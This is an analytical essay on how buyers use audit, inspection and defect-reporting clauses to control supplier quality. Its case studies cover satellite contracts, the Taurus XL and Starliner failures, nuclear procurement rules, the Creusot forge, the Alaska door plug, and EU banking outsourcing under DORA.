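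The buyer has the most leverage at the pre-shipment review, just before the satellite leaves for the launch site. If a test reveals a faulty unit while MSV's engineers are watching, Boeing has three days to describe the fault and give its opinion on whether it would materially affect the satellite. MSV doesn't have to accept that opinion, and if it issues a notice of non-conformance, Boeing must repair the fault and hold another review. Boeing also needs MSV's certificate to collect the payment tied to the review.

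But MSV's American and Canadian licences set milestones for building, launching and operating the satellites, so a refusal to ship could put the licences at risk. The contract also let MSV waive a defect permanently. A buyer facing deadlines may do so, and people outside the two companies might not learn of it.

The buyer also has to decide quickly. ViaSat had 72 hours to respond after the review. If it missed that deadline and then did not answer a reminder within one working day, the satellite passed. MSV had three days. Once the review was over, it could no longer cancel that satellite without cause.

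### Reports of defects

Boeing had to telephone MSV as soon as practicable about anything that materially threatened the quality of the work or the schedule, and then confirm it in writing. It also had to monitor the other commercial satellites it had built. If their data showed that MSV's contained a defect, Boeing had to report and correct the defect at its own expense, even if MSV had already inspected and paid for the part. Boeing had to certify at the pre-shipment review that it had done this and update the certificate just before launch.

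This notification duty is broader than most in aerospace purchase orders, because a failure on one customer's satellite can protect another customer. It works only if the manufacturer hears about failures, so ViaSat had to send Loral a monthly report on its satellite's health after launch. Loral did not have to disclose third parties' confidential information, so ViaSat might not have learned which satellite had failed or how. Loral still had to fix the same defect in ViaSat's satellite before launch.

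These duties depend on the manufacturer admitting what it knows. MSV and Boeing Satellite Systems each promised not to intentionally hide material information about faults, but a buyer could usually prove that the manufacturer had broken that promise only after a failure and a search through records.

### Payment for a satellite that works

The satellite becomes the buyer's property at intentional ignition, when someone sends the command to start the rocket's engines. From then on, ViaSat had few remedies against Loral, even if Loral's negligence had caused the defect. These limits did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Loral had to help correct faults from the ground, and it could also lose orbital performance incentives, payments the manufacturer earns while the satellite works.

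Loral could earn these incentives month by month. If the satellite failed completely for a reason Loral was responsible for, Loral kept what it had earned and lost the rest. If the rocket destroyed the satellite, ViaSat had to treat the incentives as earned at once, since Loral hadn't caused the loss. Loral also kept earning if ViaSat operated the satellite badly, or if the satellite switched to a spare component and still met the specification.

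The real amounts are redacted, but a hypothetical example shows how strong an incentive such payments provide. Suppose a manufacturer can earn $15 million in equal installments over 15 years. If the satellite fails after five years through the manufacturer's fault, the manufacturer loses the remaining $10 million. The customer can apply this penalty without an inspector because it will notice when its satellite stops working.

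Now suppose the manufacturer can save $300,000 by skipping a test. If it cares only about the incentives, it will skip the test unless that raises the chance of failure on arrival by more than two percentage points (0.02 × $15 million = $300,000). But if a dead satellite costs the buyer $250 million, a two-point increase in that chance costs the buyer $5 million on average. The incentives deter the largest risks but leave many smaller ones that a buyer would pay to avoid. A manufacturer would also worry about its next order, so its real incentive is stronger than in this example.

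### How cross-waivers work

Someone who loses a $250 million satellite would normally want to sue whoever made the part that failed. Launch contracts largely rule this out. For launches that the Federal Aviation Administration licenses, a U.S. regulation, 14 CFR 440.17, requires the participants to waive claims against one another. MSV and Boeing Satellite Systems put the waiver into effect in several steps:

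1. The launch company's contract includes a cross-waiver, under which each participant bears its own losses no matter who was at fault.
2. MSV and Boeing each agree in the satellite contract to accept that cross-waiver.
3. Each must get its contractors and subcontractors at every tier to accept it too, along with most others who have an interest in the satellite.
4. Each must get its insurers to give up subrogation, the right of an insurer that has paid a claim to sue whoever caused the loss.
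5. If either fails to bind someone and that person sues, it must pay the cost of the claim for the other participants.

Suppose a cheap valve in the rocket fails and the satellite is lost. MSV can't sue the launch company or the valve maker for the loss of its satellite, and Boeing can't sue them for its own losses. MSV's insurer pays MSV but can't recover the money from anyone else in the chain. People outside the launch, such as someone whose house is hit by debris, haven't waived their claims, and liability insurance covers those claims.

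A small valve maker could never pay for a lost satellite, and without a waiver it might need expensive insurance for every launch or refuse to sell to rocket builders. But with a waiver, a careless supplier loses little more than future business and perhaps some performance payments. In the inspection model, this makes L smaller, so the buyer has to inspect more often or more effectively to get the same result.

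The waiver also reaches further down the supply chain than the right of access. It protects a tier-four firm from MSV's claims, but the access clause does not let MSV's engineers into that firm's plant. A buyer that waives claims against such firms would do well to ask for more information about their work in return.

### What insurers ask to be told

Because the owner can't recover its loss from the other participants, it usually buys launch insurance. The insurer has no contract with the manufacturer, so it gets its information through the buyer. Boeing had to prepare a technical presentation for MSV's insurance brokers and underwriters (the people who decide whether to cover a risk and at what price), meet with them and answer their questions. Insurers could ask specific, reasonable questions about the satellite's design, testing, quality control, launch and behaviour in orbit.

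Boeing also had to supply any certificate that the insurers reasonably required, and to seek the licences that foreign insurers needed to enter its plant. This effectively gave the insurers a limited audit right under someone else's contract. What insurers learn can affect the premium, and a manufacturer whose satellites cost more to insure will be less attractive to buyers.

Insurance terms also shape the purchase contract. XM Satellite Radio and Boeing Satellite Systems International took their definition of a total loss from the launch policy. MSV and Boeing agreed to adjust when the risk passed to MSV, so that there would be no gap between Boeing's ground insurance and MSV's launch insurance.

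Insurance may make the buyer less careful, as Trout's framework would predict. When a satellite fails, a fully insured owner loses its revenue and some years of work but gets its money back. The insurer is also further from the factory than the buyer's resident engineers. If a metal supplier sends Boeing a false certificate, Boeing may in good faith pass it on to the insurer as proof of quality.

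### Taurus XL and the certificates

The Taurus XL case centres on this kind of false certificate. NASA puts the cost of the two lost missions at more than $700 million. SPI, the aluminium supplier, disputes that its metal caused the failures, and no court has decided who was liable.

SPI's own tests and audits, its customers' visits and the outside laboratory might all have exposed the fraud, but SPI either controlled the results or prepared for the visitors. Its staff also cut some test samples in ways the specifications did not allow, which a visitor would have noticed only if they knew the standard well and were in the laboratory at the right moment.

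Each firm above SPI in the supply chain could have a complete quality file and still know only what SPI had typed about the metal on one form, so having more tiers check for a certificate added little.

According to the Justice Department's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, SPI's presses produced metal of inconsistent quality. Reporting honest results would have meant scrapping some of it and delaying orders, and staff bonuses depended partly on production. The falsification continued for more than four years after the second satellite was lost.

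A buyer's own tests would have been harder to defeat. Suppose one lot in 20 has a false certificate and would fail an honest test. A buyer that tests 20 random lots has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one bad lot (1 − 0.95²⁰), and with 60 lots the chance is about 95 percent. A single clear failure would justify searching the supplier's records, even if nobody saw the supplier falsify a certificate. Testing might not save a rocket that used a bad lot, but it could end a fraud years earlier.

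NASA owned the satellites, so it had a strong reason to care about this metal, but it had a poor way of checking it. The case therefore counts against the prediction that buyers will catch faults that would destroy their own product, though they may do so when they can see the fault.

The companies agreed to pay a total of $46 million. Some of it was for the Missile Defense Agency and commercial customers, so NASA recovered less than 7 percent of what it says it lost. The Justice Department lists sums closer to the cost of investigating the problem and replacing parts. NASA had spent about $9 million on investigations and related work, and the missile agency faced about $15.3 million in costs for replacement joints.

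The payment was still about 25 times the $1.8 million that SPI forfeited as profit on the falsified orders. On those figures, a company that foresaw the penalty should have behaved honestly if it saw even a 4 percent chance of getting caught. SPI's managers may have thought the chance was lower, and the people altering the results may have been thinking about their bonuses rather than the company's losses. The laboratory supervisor later received a three-year prison sentence.

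This money came from the mail fraud case and a civil claim under the False Claims Act, which punishes those who cheat the government. None of it came from an ordinary claim for breach of contract. The companies also automated the tensile tests and audited all their American testing laboratories. Automation seems the more useful change because it gives people fewer chances to retype a result.

### The strut in Falcon 9

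On 28 June 2015 a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket carrying cargo to the International Space Station for NASA broke up a little over two minutes after launch. SpaceX blamed the failure of the mission, CRS-7, on a steel strut that held a bottle of helium inside an oxygen tank. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said an outside supplier had made the strut, which should have withstood 10,000 pounds of force but broke at about 2,000. SpaceX said it would stop using those struts and test their replacements one by one.

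NASA commissioned its own review and published a summary in 2018. The reviewers agreed that the strut assembly could have failed, but put more of the blame on SpaceX. They found that SpaceX had chosen an industrial-grade steel part over an aerospace-grade one for a critical job at very low temperatures, had not tested it adequately, and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice about safety margins.

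The two accounts imply different remedies. If the supplier sent a bad part, SpaceX needed to test the parts it received or audit the supplier's plant. If SpaceX chose the wrong kind of part, an audit of the supplier might have found nothing wrong, and someone needed to question SpaceX's design. SpaceX had an obvious reason to favour the first account. NASA's reviewers had less reason to favour either, although NASA had approved SpaceX as a carrier and depended on it for deliveries.

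SpaceX could have tested every strut before the accident, and its decision to do so afterward suggests that it accepted part of the criticism. It might also have helped if SpaceX had stated in the purchase order exactly where the strut would be used, because the supplier could then have objected.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule is the best-documented case of a buyer choosing to watch its supplier less closely. In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station under its Commercial Crew Program. The companies own the spacecraft and sell NASA the flights at a fixed price.

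Starliner launched with two astronauts on 5 June 2024 for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. According to NASA, problems with the propulsion system appeared in orbit and the flight lasted 93 days. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

On 19 February 2026 NASA released the report of an independent team that had spent about a year investigating Boeing's Starliner. According to passages quoted by SpaceQ, NASA's "hands-off contract approach limited insight into the Starliner's development". The passages also criticise Boeing for weak systems engineering and for relying on subcontractors without enough oversight, which left gaps in the qualification of the hardware (the tests that show a design can survive a flight). Another passage, quoted by Behind the Black, a blog sceptical of NASA's conclusions,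 attributes the reduced insight and oversight to the decision to buy flights as a commercial service.

Aerospace America reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, listed a "limited touch" approach to buying and managing Starliner among the organisational root causes. This approach had left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft for astronauts with confidence. Isaacman criticised both NASA and Boeing, as NASASpaceflight (2026) also notes. Boeing replied that the report would reinforce its existing efforts to improve.

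NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* finds that NASA did not use this right, and so never fully analysed the failures in the simulations. A stronger clause would not have helped with those failures unless NASA had invoked it.

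The inspector general attributes this to NASA's overconfidence in Boeing, which had long experience of spaceflight and was using some components that had flown before. This fits the economic model, in which a buyer stops auditing when it thinks a fault is unlikely enough. NASA underestimated the likelihood of a fault, and auditing less made that mistake harder to discover. A staff shortage also limited how much data the agency could have examined.

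NASA OIG found that NASA took 21 months to classify the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because its rules on reporting mishaps were ambiguous. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia have the same classification. A notification duty must clearly define what the parties have to report, or they can spend months arguing about whether it applies.

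NASA had financial power over Boeing but did not use it consistently. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, on top of $43 million in 2019, because NASA had authorised flights before it was certain that they would take place. Boeing's original contract provided for six operational missions. According to The Space Review, NASA modified the contract in November 2025 rather than ending it. The next Starliner flight will carry cargo, and NASA is unlikely to certify the capsule for astronauts before 2027.

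This partly fits the prediction that buyers seldom drop a supplier they can't easily replace. NASA had a second supplier, and without one the two astronauts would have had fewer ways home. But NASA wanted two suppliers, and it still needs more flights than it has ordered to keep the station fully crewed until 2030.

### Crew Dragon and the case for oversight

Isaacman has described a move from insight towards hands-on oversight, according to Astronomy. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule makes the argument for that change less certain. NASA bought it under the same programme as Boeing's capsule, in the same year and with the same kind of fixed-price contract. SpaceX's contract was initially worth $2.6 billion and Boeing's $4.2 billion. Yet NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, and it had flown 12 crewed missions by the time of the inspector general's report.

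A hands-off contract can't fully explain Starliner's problems, then. The companies differed in other ways, including their engineering and their reliance on subcontractors. NASA may also have used similar rights differently. If it trusted Boeing because of the company's history, it may have watched SpaceX more closely, and Crew Dragon's success would then support the case for scrutiny. Two companies are too few to separate these explanations. The root cause of Starliner's thruster trouble is still unknown, so nobody can say which inspection would have found it.

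Full oversight has also failed. NASA owned the space shuttles and directed the work on them, and a group of outside experts, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, provided further oversight. NASA still lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. SpaceQ notes that investigators of both disasters cited schedule pressure, as did the Starliner team. A buyer with the power to approve every decision can still approve a bad one because it wants to launch.

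Oversight also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If NASA tells Boeing to change a valve and the new valve fails, Boeing can reasonably say that the choice was NASA's. Satellite buyers avoid some of this by keeping the right to see everything and refuse the finished product, while letting the manufacturer decide how to build it. This probably works better for a manufacturer that has built many similar satellites than for a company building its first crewed capsule, because with a new design the buyer and the manufacturer are both still learning what to test.

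The three failures suggest where access is worth paying for. NASA needed test results that had not come through SPI, a chance to question SpaceX's choice of steel, and enough engineers to study Boeing's simulator data. Permission to enter a plant would not have supplied any of these by itself. When the buyer has the people and the data, the pre-shipment review gives it real power, because the manufacturer can't ship or collect its payment until any fault is fixed or waived.

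It is hard to know how often buyers use that power. When a buyer's engineer finds a cracked bracket before launch, the manufacturer replaces it, and neither company has any reason to announce the fault. The published cases are therefore mostly failures, which makes access look less useful than it probably is. Manufacturers and insurers could produce a fairer estimate by comparing the faults buyers found on the ground with those that later appeared in orbit, but they would have to share records their contracts treat as confidential.

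## Nuclear power, aviation and banking, where law requires the clauses

A buyer with a right to inspect can choose not to use it, as NASA did with Boeing's simulator data for Starliner. Nuclear plants, aircraft manufacturers and banks have less choice, because public law requires them to pass certain duties on to their suppliers, and a regulator may check whether they did. A supplier gains little by refusing such a clause, because its other customers in the industry have to ask for it too.

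In the inspection model, a law can raise p, the chance of an audit, by making audits compulsory. It can also raise L, the supplier's loss if caught, by adding a public penalty to the lost orders. It has less effect on d, the chance that an audit detects a fault, because d depends mostly on what the auditor examines and how well the supplier has prepared.

### Defects that suppliers must report to the regulator

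The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a rule on defects, 10 CFR Part 21. It covers "basic components", broadly the parts on which a plant's safety depends. Anyone subject to the rule who buys such a part must state in the purchase document that Part 21 applies. The requirement has been in force since January 1978, according to *§ 21.31 Procurement documents* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

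Part 21 requires directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms and their suppliers to tell the NRC about defective parts. Under an ordinary notification duty, such as Aerojet Rocketdyne's, the supplier tells its customer, which may keep the news to itself to protect its schedule. In an older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Part 21 duty applies when an officer has information "reasonably indicating" that a component has a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or that it breaks a rule related to such a hazard. The officer must then notify the commission immediately, unless he or she knows that it already has adequate information. The enforcement sections of NRC's *10 CFR Part 21* cover failure to notify and criminal penalties.

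This avoids the privity problem. A valve maker three tiers down has no contract with the power plant, but it has a duty to the NRC, and it learns from the line in its customer's purchase order that the duty applies to this valve. The law also requires it to put the same line in its own orders for basic components, which passes the clause down the supply chain.

The duty falls on people who may gain little from staying silent. If a company would save $2 million by hiding a defect, its quality director won't receive that money but could face the penalty. This should help bring to light honest mistakes that a firm would prefer not to mention. It probably does less against fraud, because someone who is already altering test results, as SPI's staff did with aluminium for the Taurus XL rockets, has a lot to lose by confessing.

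Appendix B to Part 50 of the same regulations sets the quality-assurance criteria for nuclear plants. The NRC inspects suppliers for compliance with Appendix B and Part 21 "as passed down by licensees and applicants" in their purchase documents. The contract binds the supplier to a public standard, and NRC inspectors can check whether the supplier's factory meets it.

The buyer keeps some discretion over which requirements to pass down to suppliers. For packages that carry radioactive material, eCFR's *§ 71.109 Procurement document control* requires licence holders to call for adequate quality in their own purchases and those of their contractors and subcontractors. They must also make those firms run a quality-assurance programme, but only "to the extent necessary".

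*NRC Update* (Galletti and Fitzgerald, 2023) lists findings under these criteria against two suppliers, Target Rock for how it corrected problems and Reuter-Stokes for how it identified and controlled materials and parts.

### One audit for all the utilities

The NRC visits few suppliers itself. In fiscal year 2025, its vendor inspectors carried out 13 inspections and three licensing audits, and observed one audit by the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), an industry body.

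All the American nuclear utilities and several foreign ones founded the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) in 1989. In its pooled audits, a team led by one member audits a supplier and the members share the result. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*, the commission accepts these audits as an alternative to its own vendor inspections and sometimes sends staff to observe them. The NRC's *2022 Trip reports issued for the NUPIC audits* lists two such visits that year, one to a cable maker in Connecticut and one to a firm in Chicago.

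The members assign audit teams the year before a visit, according to *Audit Team & Supplier Interface* (Larson, 2022). The team leader normally agrees on a date with the supplier six to eight months ahead, and every member receives a notice and a preliminary worksheet 90 days before the visit.

In 1990 the nuclear industry committed itself to "performance-based" audits, which examine design, manufacturing controls, inspection and testing. NUPIC contrasts these with audits that mostly review paperwork. An auditor who watches a test can see that a machine is running at the wrong speed, which no certificate would show. But a plant with six months' notice could prepare for the visit, as SPI did.

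Sharing audits saves a lot of money. If 20 utilities buy from the same pump maker and an audit costs $50,000, separate audits would cost them $1 million in total. They could instead spend $200,000 on one thorough joint audit and save $800,000. A pump maker that fails the joint audit also risks losing all 20 customers at once, as in the collective penalty that Caro and colleagues modelled.

A mistake in a joint audit also affects every member. Suppose 20 utilities each run their own audit, and each audit independently has a 30 percent chance of catching a forged certificate. At least one utility would almost certainly catch it (1 − 0.7²⁰ is over 99.9 percent) and could warn the others. A single joint audit of the same quality would miss the forgery 70 percent of the time, and all 20 utilities would then accept the part. The members therefore need to spend some of their savings on a better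 audit.

The industry has also looked for ways to audit less often. Under *EB 16-28a*, a bulletin from the trade association Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), utilities would use the full 36 months that the rules allow between audits, plus a grace period of up to 25 percent, which could stretch the interval to 45 months. In the inspection model, d × L would then have to be at least 3.75 times a supplier's yearly saving from cheating, up from three times.

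### The Creusot forge

Creusot Forge in eastern France belonged to Areva, a state-owned manufacturer, and made heavy steel parts for reactors in several countries. In late 2014, some areas of the steel in the reactor vessel for a new plant at Flamanville turned out to be less tough than expected. France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, pressed Areva to review the forge's work. Areva delivered its conclusions in October 2015, but ASN (2016) judged the review "relatively superficial", partly because it went back only to 2010.

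ASN told Areva to extend its review back to at least 2004, when the forge made its first parts for this type of reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks*. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts produced since 1965. About 50 were still in service in France, according to Power Magazine's *Areva Admits to “Irregularities” in Hundreds of Nuclear Plant Components*. The production files contained inconsistencies, modifications or omissions in manufacturing parameters or test results.

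In a letter of 12 December 2005, ASN warned EDF, the utility that runs France's reactors, of manufacturing irregularities at the forge and urged it to monitor the forge closely, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Areva disclosed the problems with the 400 parts more than ten years later. ASN had the same suspicions throughout, so the delay was partly the regulator's failure.

Altered records probably helped hide the irregularities from auditors, as they did at SPI. The Flamanville discovery started with the metal, and the review of the files came afterwards.

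Areva then began reviewing 6,000 manufacturing files from 1965 to 2013. According to De Clercq, the outside auditor Apave could not reach an overall conclusion about the forge's pre-2010 work, and the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation. The files had survived, but under a seven-year retention period like Northrop Grumman's, a buyer might have had no records to check for a 1965 part still in a reactor.

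ASN's *Areva NP’s Creusot Forge Plant* gives an early count of 87 irregularities affecting EDF's operating reactors and 20 affecting equipment for Flamanville. De Clercq reports that French and foreign regulators saw no safety risk in the irregularities Areva had disclosed. The forge nonetheless stopped commercial production in late 2016, and two EDF reactors stayed shut for months because of problems with its components.

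The regulators of the forge's foreign customers worked together once the problem was public. In late 2016, American, British, Canadian, Chinese and Finnish inspectors joined ASN at the plant for a week, according to ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant*.

ASN also put pressure on the buyer, EDF. It asked EDF to extend the review to every file for components the forge had made for its reactors, and in September 2017 it made restarting the reactors conditional on specific results, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). An idle reactor earns nothing, so EDF had a financial reason to get the files checked quickly. A contract with the forge could not have created that incentive, because EDF could have chosen not to enforce it.

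### Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an American aircraft manufacturer that holds a production certificate to have a quality system covering its suppliers' work as well as its own. The manufacturer, which the FAA supervises, can hardly supervise its suppliers without access to their plants and records, so the rule makes audit clauses practically compulsory.

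Spirit AeroSystems made the fuselage of Boeing's 737 MAX. On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline doesn't use. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Spirit had made and installed the plug. A worker at Boeing's factory later removed it to fix defects in the fuselage, according to AvioRadar's *Final report on Alaska Airlines incident reveals deep failures*. Someone then closed it without putting back the four bolts that secured it. Investigators never found the bolts or learned who closed the plug. They told a public meeting covered by Michigan Public (2025) that even one bolt could have prevented the accident.

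The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated, reports in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing's procedures reserved work on the door plug for specific technicians, but none of them were working when someone closed it. Nobody had properly documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it.

Defects in the fuselage led to the repair, but Boeing lost track of the bolts in its own factory, so a better clause in Spirit's contract would not have ensured that they were put back. Boeing's audit rights let it inspect its suppliers, but the FAA and Boeing's customers had to oversee Boeing itself.

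A missing record is also harder to find than an altered one. Investigators could see the changed numbers on SPI's original forms, but a file can look complete even when nobody recorded a job. An auditor would have to start from the aircraft and work out which records should exist.

After the accident the FAA spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production at both companies. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37 percent, and Spirit failed seven of 13, or 54 percent, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024), which took the figures from the New York Times. (FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* says that Spirit failed six. BusinessLIVE (2024) reports that it passed six and failed the rest, so FLYING may have mixed up the two numbers.)

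These shares don't prove that Spirit was worse. With only 13 audits of one company, a gap of 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the FAA may have chosen what to check because it already expected trouble. The details are more worrying than the totals. BusinessLIVE reports that Boeing failed a check on the door plug, while Spirit failed one on its installation. The FAA's administrator said the problems went beyond paperwork to matters such as tool management and the order in which people did the work.

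The FAA gave both companies a summary but did not publish it, according to Fortune's *Boeing audit turns up ‘multiple instances’ of ‘non-compliance issues,’ FAA says* (2024). Airlines therefore had to rely on a newspaper's account of a leaked presentation.

In its final report, dated 10 July 2025, the NTSB identified the probable cause as Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. It also cited the FAA's inadequate oversight and audit processes as contributing factors, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*. Airport Industry-News adds that the FAA had not effectively dealt with known problems in Boeing's record keeping, despite repeated signs of them. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

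American law had assigned responsibility for every link in this supply chain, but making a buyer responsible for its supplier's quality is of limited use when the buyer can't control the quality of its own work. Boeing could also hardly threaten to stop buying fuselages from Spirit, because that would have stopped its own production line.

### What European banks must put in their contracts

Banks hand much of their computing to a few outside firms and stay responsible for the result, as Boeing did with its fuselages. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed these contracts for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 28 requires financial firms to manage the risk, keep a register of their contracts and plan how they would leave a provider. Article 30 lists terms that the contracts must contain.

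Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* summarises the required terms, which cover incident notices, disaster recovery, data access and return, termination, cooperation with regulators, audit and inspection, and subcontracting. If the service supports a "critical or important function", such as processing payments, the contract must impose further duties on the provider. For example, the provider must take part in tests in which specialists imitate a real cyberattack, and it takes on more duties over its subcontractors.

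These terms depend on each other. A bank that finds a serious fault can credibly threaten to leave only if it has the right to terminate and can get its data back in a usable form. With an audit right but no workable exit, the bank would be like a buyer with only one supplier.

DORA probably helps small banks most. A large cloud company could refuse a regional bank's request to inspect its data centre, but it can't sell to EU banks if it refuses terms the law requires all of them to include. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* finds that the duty to submit registers led firms to renegotiate, because they had to map their contracts and fix the gaps. The terms it mentions include audit and access rights, subcontracting and exit.

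These duties also reach AI companies that sell to banks. On 31 July 2026, the EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks from frontier AI models. Mondaq notes that the statement puts no new legal obligations on providers, but they should expect closer questions about their cybersecurity, governance and subcontractors.

### Which contracts banks audit

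The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 banks, which had 29,022 active contracts for critical functions at the end of 2022. By the banks' own assessment, 3,507 of these contracts, or 12 percent, did not comply with the European guidelines on outsourcing that applied before DORA. Nobody had audited 2,123 of the non-compliant contracts in the previous three years, and 741 had not had a risk assessment in that time.

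The unaudited contracts make up 61 percent of the non-compliant ones but only 7 percent of all critical contracts. The true figure for all critical contracts is almost certainly higher than 7 percent, because the ECB gives no audit figure for the 25,515 contracts that banks called compliant. If those went unaudited half as often as the non-compliant ones, which is only a guess, about a third of all critical contracts would have had no audit in three years.

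The ECB warns that the true rate of non-compliance may be higher than the banks report. Nearly two thirds of the critical contracts are with firms in the same banking group or network, where an audit is more like SPI's internal audit than a customer's visit. Despite these limitations, the ECB took the figures as a clear sign that the banks concerned were not giving the matter enough attention.

A year later, the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) reported non-compliance of 9.9 percent, down about two percentage points. It also reported more contracts whose last audit was over three years old. Critics of private contracting would roughly expect this, since adding a clause to a contract costs banks less than sending people to use it. But the total number of contracts also grew, which could explain part of the increase.

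Banks have limited capacity to audit their providers. The average bank had 98 critical contracts with 57 outside providers at the end of 2022, and auditing each provider every three years would take 19 audits a year. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) finds that contracts have four subcontractors on average. The bank's audit terms could be left out of the agreement with any one of them.

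Pooled audits can save effort, and EU rules allow banks to use them. Suppose 60 banks run critical functions on the same cloud and each audits it every three years. The provider would receive 20 visits a year, and on most of them auditors would ask similar questions about the same buildings and controls. If the banks instead sent one joint team every year, the provider would receive one visit a year, and each bank would get new results annually instead of every three years.

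A provider may prefer to give its customers a certificate, partly for the good reason that its machines also hold other customers' data. A pooled audit should detect more than a certification audit by a firm the provider hired, because the banks choose the auditor and the questions. But if the pooled team misses a fault, every bank misses it, a weakness utilities know from NUPIC. Each bank also still has to check its own setup, which may be unsafe even on a well-run cloud.

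In 2025 the ECB replaced its own data collection on outsourcing with DORA's register. The register's first data confirmed that banks rely on a few providers, especially cloud companies, and would struggle to replace them or bring the work back in-house.

### Supervisors who inspect the provider

DORA also lets supervisors oversee the most important providers directly. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets named the first critical providers on 18 November 2025, according to the law firm Katten. The 19 providers include large cloud companies and data centre operators (Few-Wiegratz 2026, *DORA ESA Oversight Framework*).

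One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider, and its staff work with examiners from national supervisors. EIOPA, the insurance authority, describes a cycle in which the overseers assess a provider's risks, plan and carry out examinations, issue recommendations and follow them up. The overseers can request information, investigate and inspect on site. According to Few-Wiegratz, they can also impose penalty payments on a provider that does not comply.

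The critical providers pay fees for this oversight from 2026 (PwC Legal, 2026), but they don't choose their examiners. The arrangement shares two features with the audit reform in Gujarat, where a central fund paid auditors whom researchers assigned at random. Nobody has yet tested whether this oversight similarly improves results at cloud companies.

The bank stays responsible for its own contract. If overseers identify a risk in their recommendations to a provider, the ECB informs the banks concerned, which must consider it when managing that provider, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. This division of work is sensible because overseers may see problems that a single bank would miss, and banks can use their contracts to demand a fix.

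Supervisors have weaker powers outside their own jurisdiction. Under a memorandum of January 2026, EU authorities can inspect a critical provider's premises in Britain only if the provider consents and the British regulators don't object. They must normally give three to six weeks' notice, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*. A bank's contractual audit right could be stronger there because the provider already agreed to it in the contract.

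The first year of incident reports shows a clear need for some kind of control. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent of them (roughly 980) came from failures attributable to third parties, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. However, PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* explains that "third parties" here include in-house technology providers and other financial firms, so the cloud companies' share is smaller. Two thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. There is also no earlier year for comparison, so the count can't yet be used to judge whether DORA's clauses prevent failures.

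### Bargaining power, shared audits and regulators compared

| | American nuclear power | American aircraft | European banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bargaining power | Utilities can withdraw their orders together | Boeing depended on Spirit for fuselages | Banks find most critical outside services hard to replace |
| Shared audits | NUPIC audits on behalf of its members | Suppliers' audit results go into industry databases | EU rules allow pooled audits |
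| Regulator's access to suppliers | The NRC inspects against terms in purchase documents | The FAA audited Spirit along with Boeing | EU authorities oversee 19 critical providers |

Of the three industries, banking has the least leverage over its suppliers. According to the ECB, about 82 percent of the critical functions that banks outsource would be difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Banks would also find it difficult or impossible to bring 95 percent of those functions back in-house. So for roughly 78 percent of all critical outsourced functions, a bank that discovers a serious fault can't easily switch providers or do the work itself. Half of the spending on critical outside services goes to only 30 providers, and requiring termination clauses by law can't change that.

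Nuclear utilities have gone furthest with shared audits, perhaps partly because they seldom compete for customers as banks do. A disaster at one plant can also turn the public and the regulator against all of them, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Banks have a similar reason, since a cloud failure can hit several of them at once, but each may hope that the others will do the auditing.

Regulators make the clauses harder to ignore, but they can be slow too. ASN wrote to EDF in 2005 and did not get a full account until 2016. The FAA knew about Boeing's record-keeping problems before the door plug blew out. In both industries, the authorities investigated much more closely after physical evidence appeared, weak steel in one case and a hole in an aircraft in the other. The evidence supports only part of the prediction that contracts work better when the law requires them and somebody checks.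 The law clearly gets the clauses into contracts, but it is hard to say how many accidents they have prevented, because none of these industries has a comparison group of similar firms without such a law.

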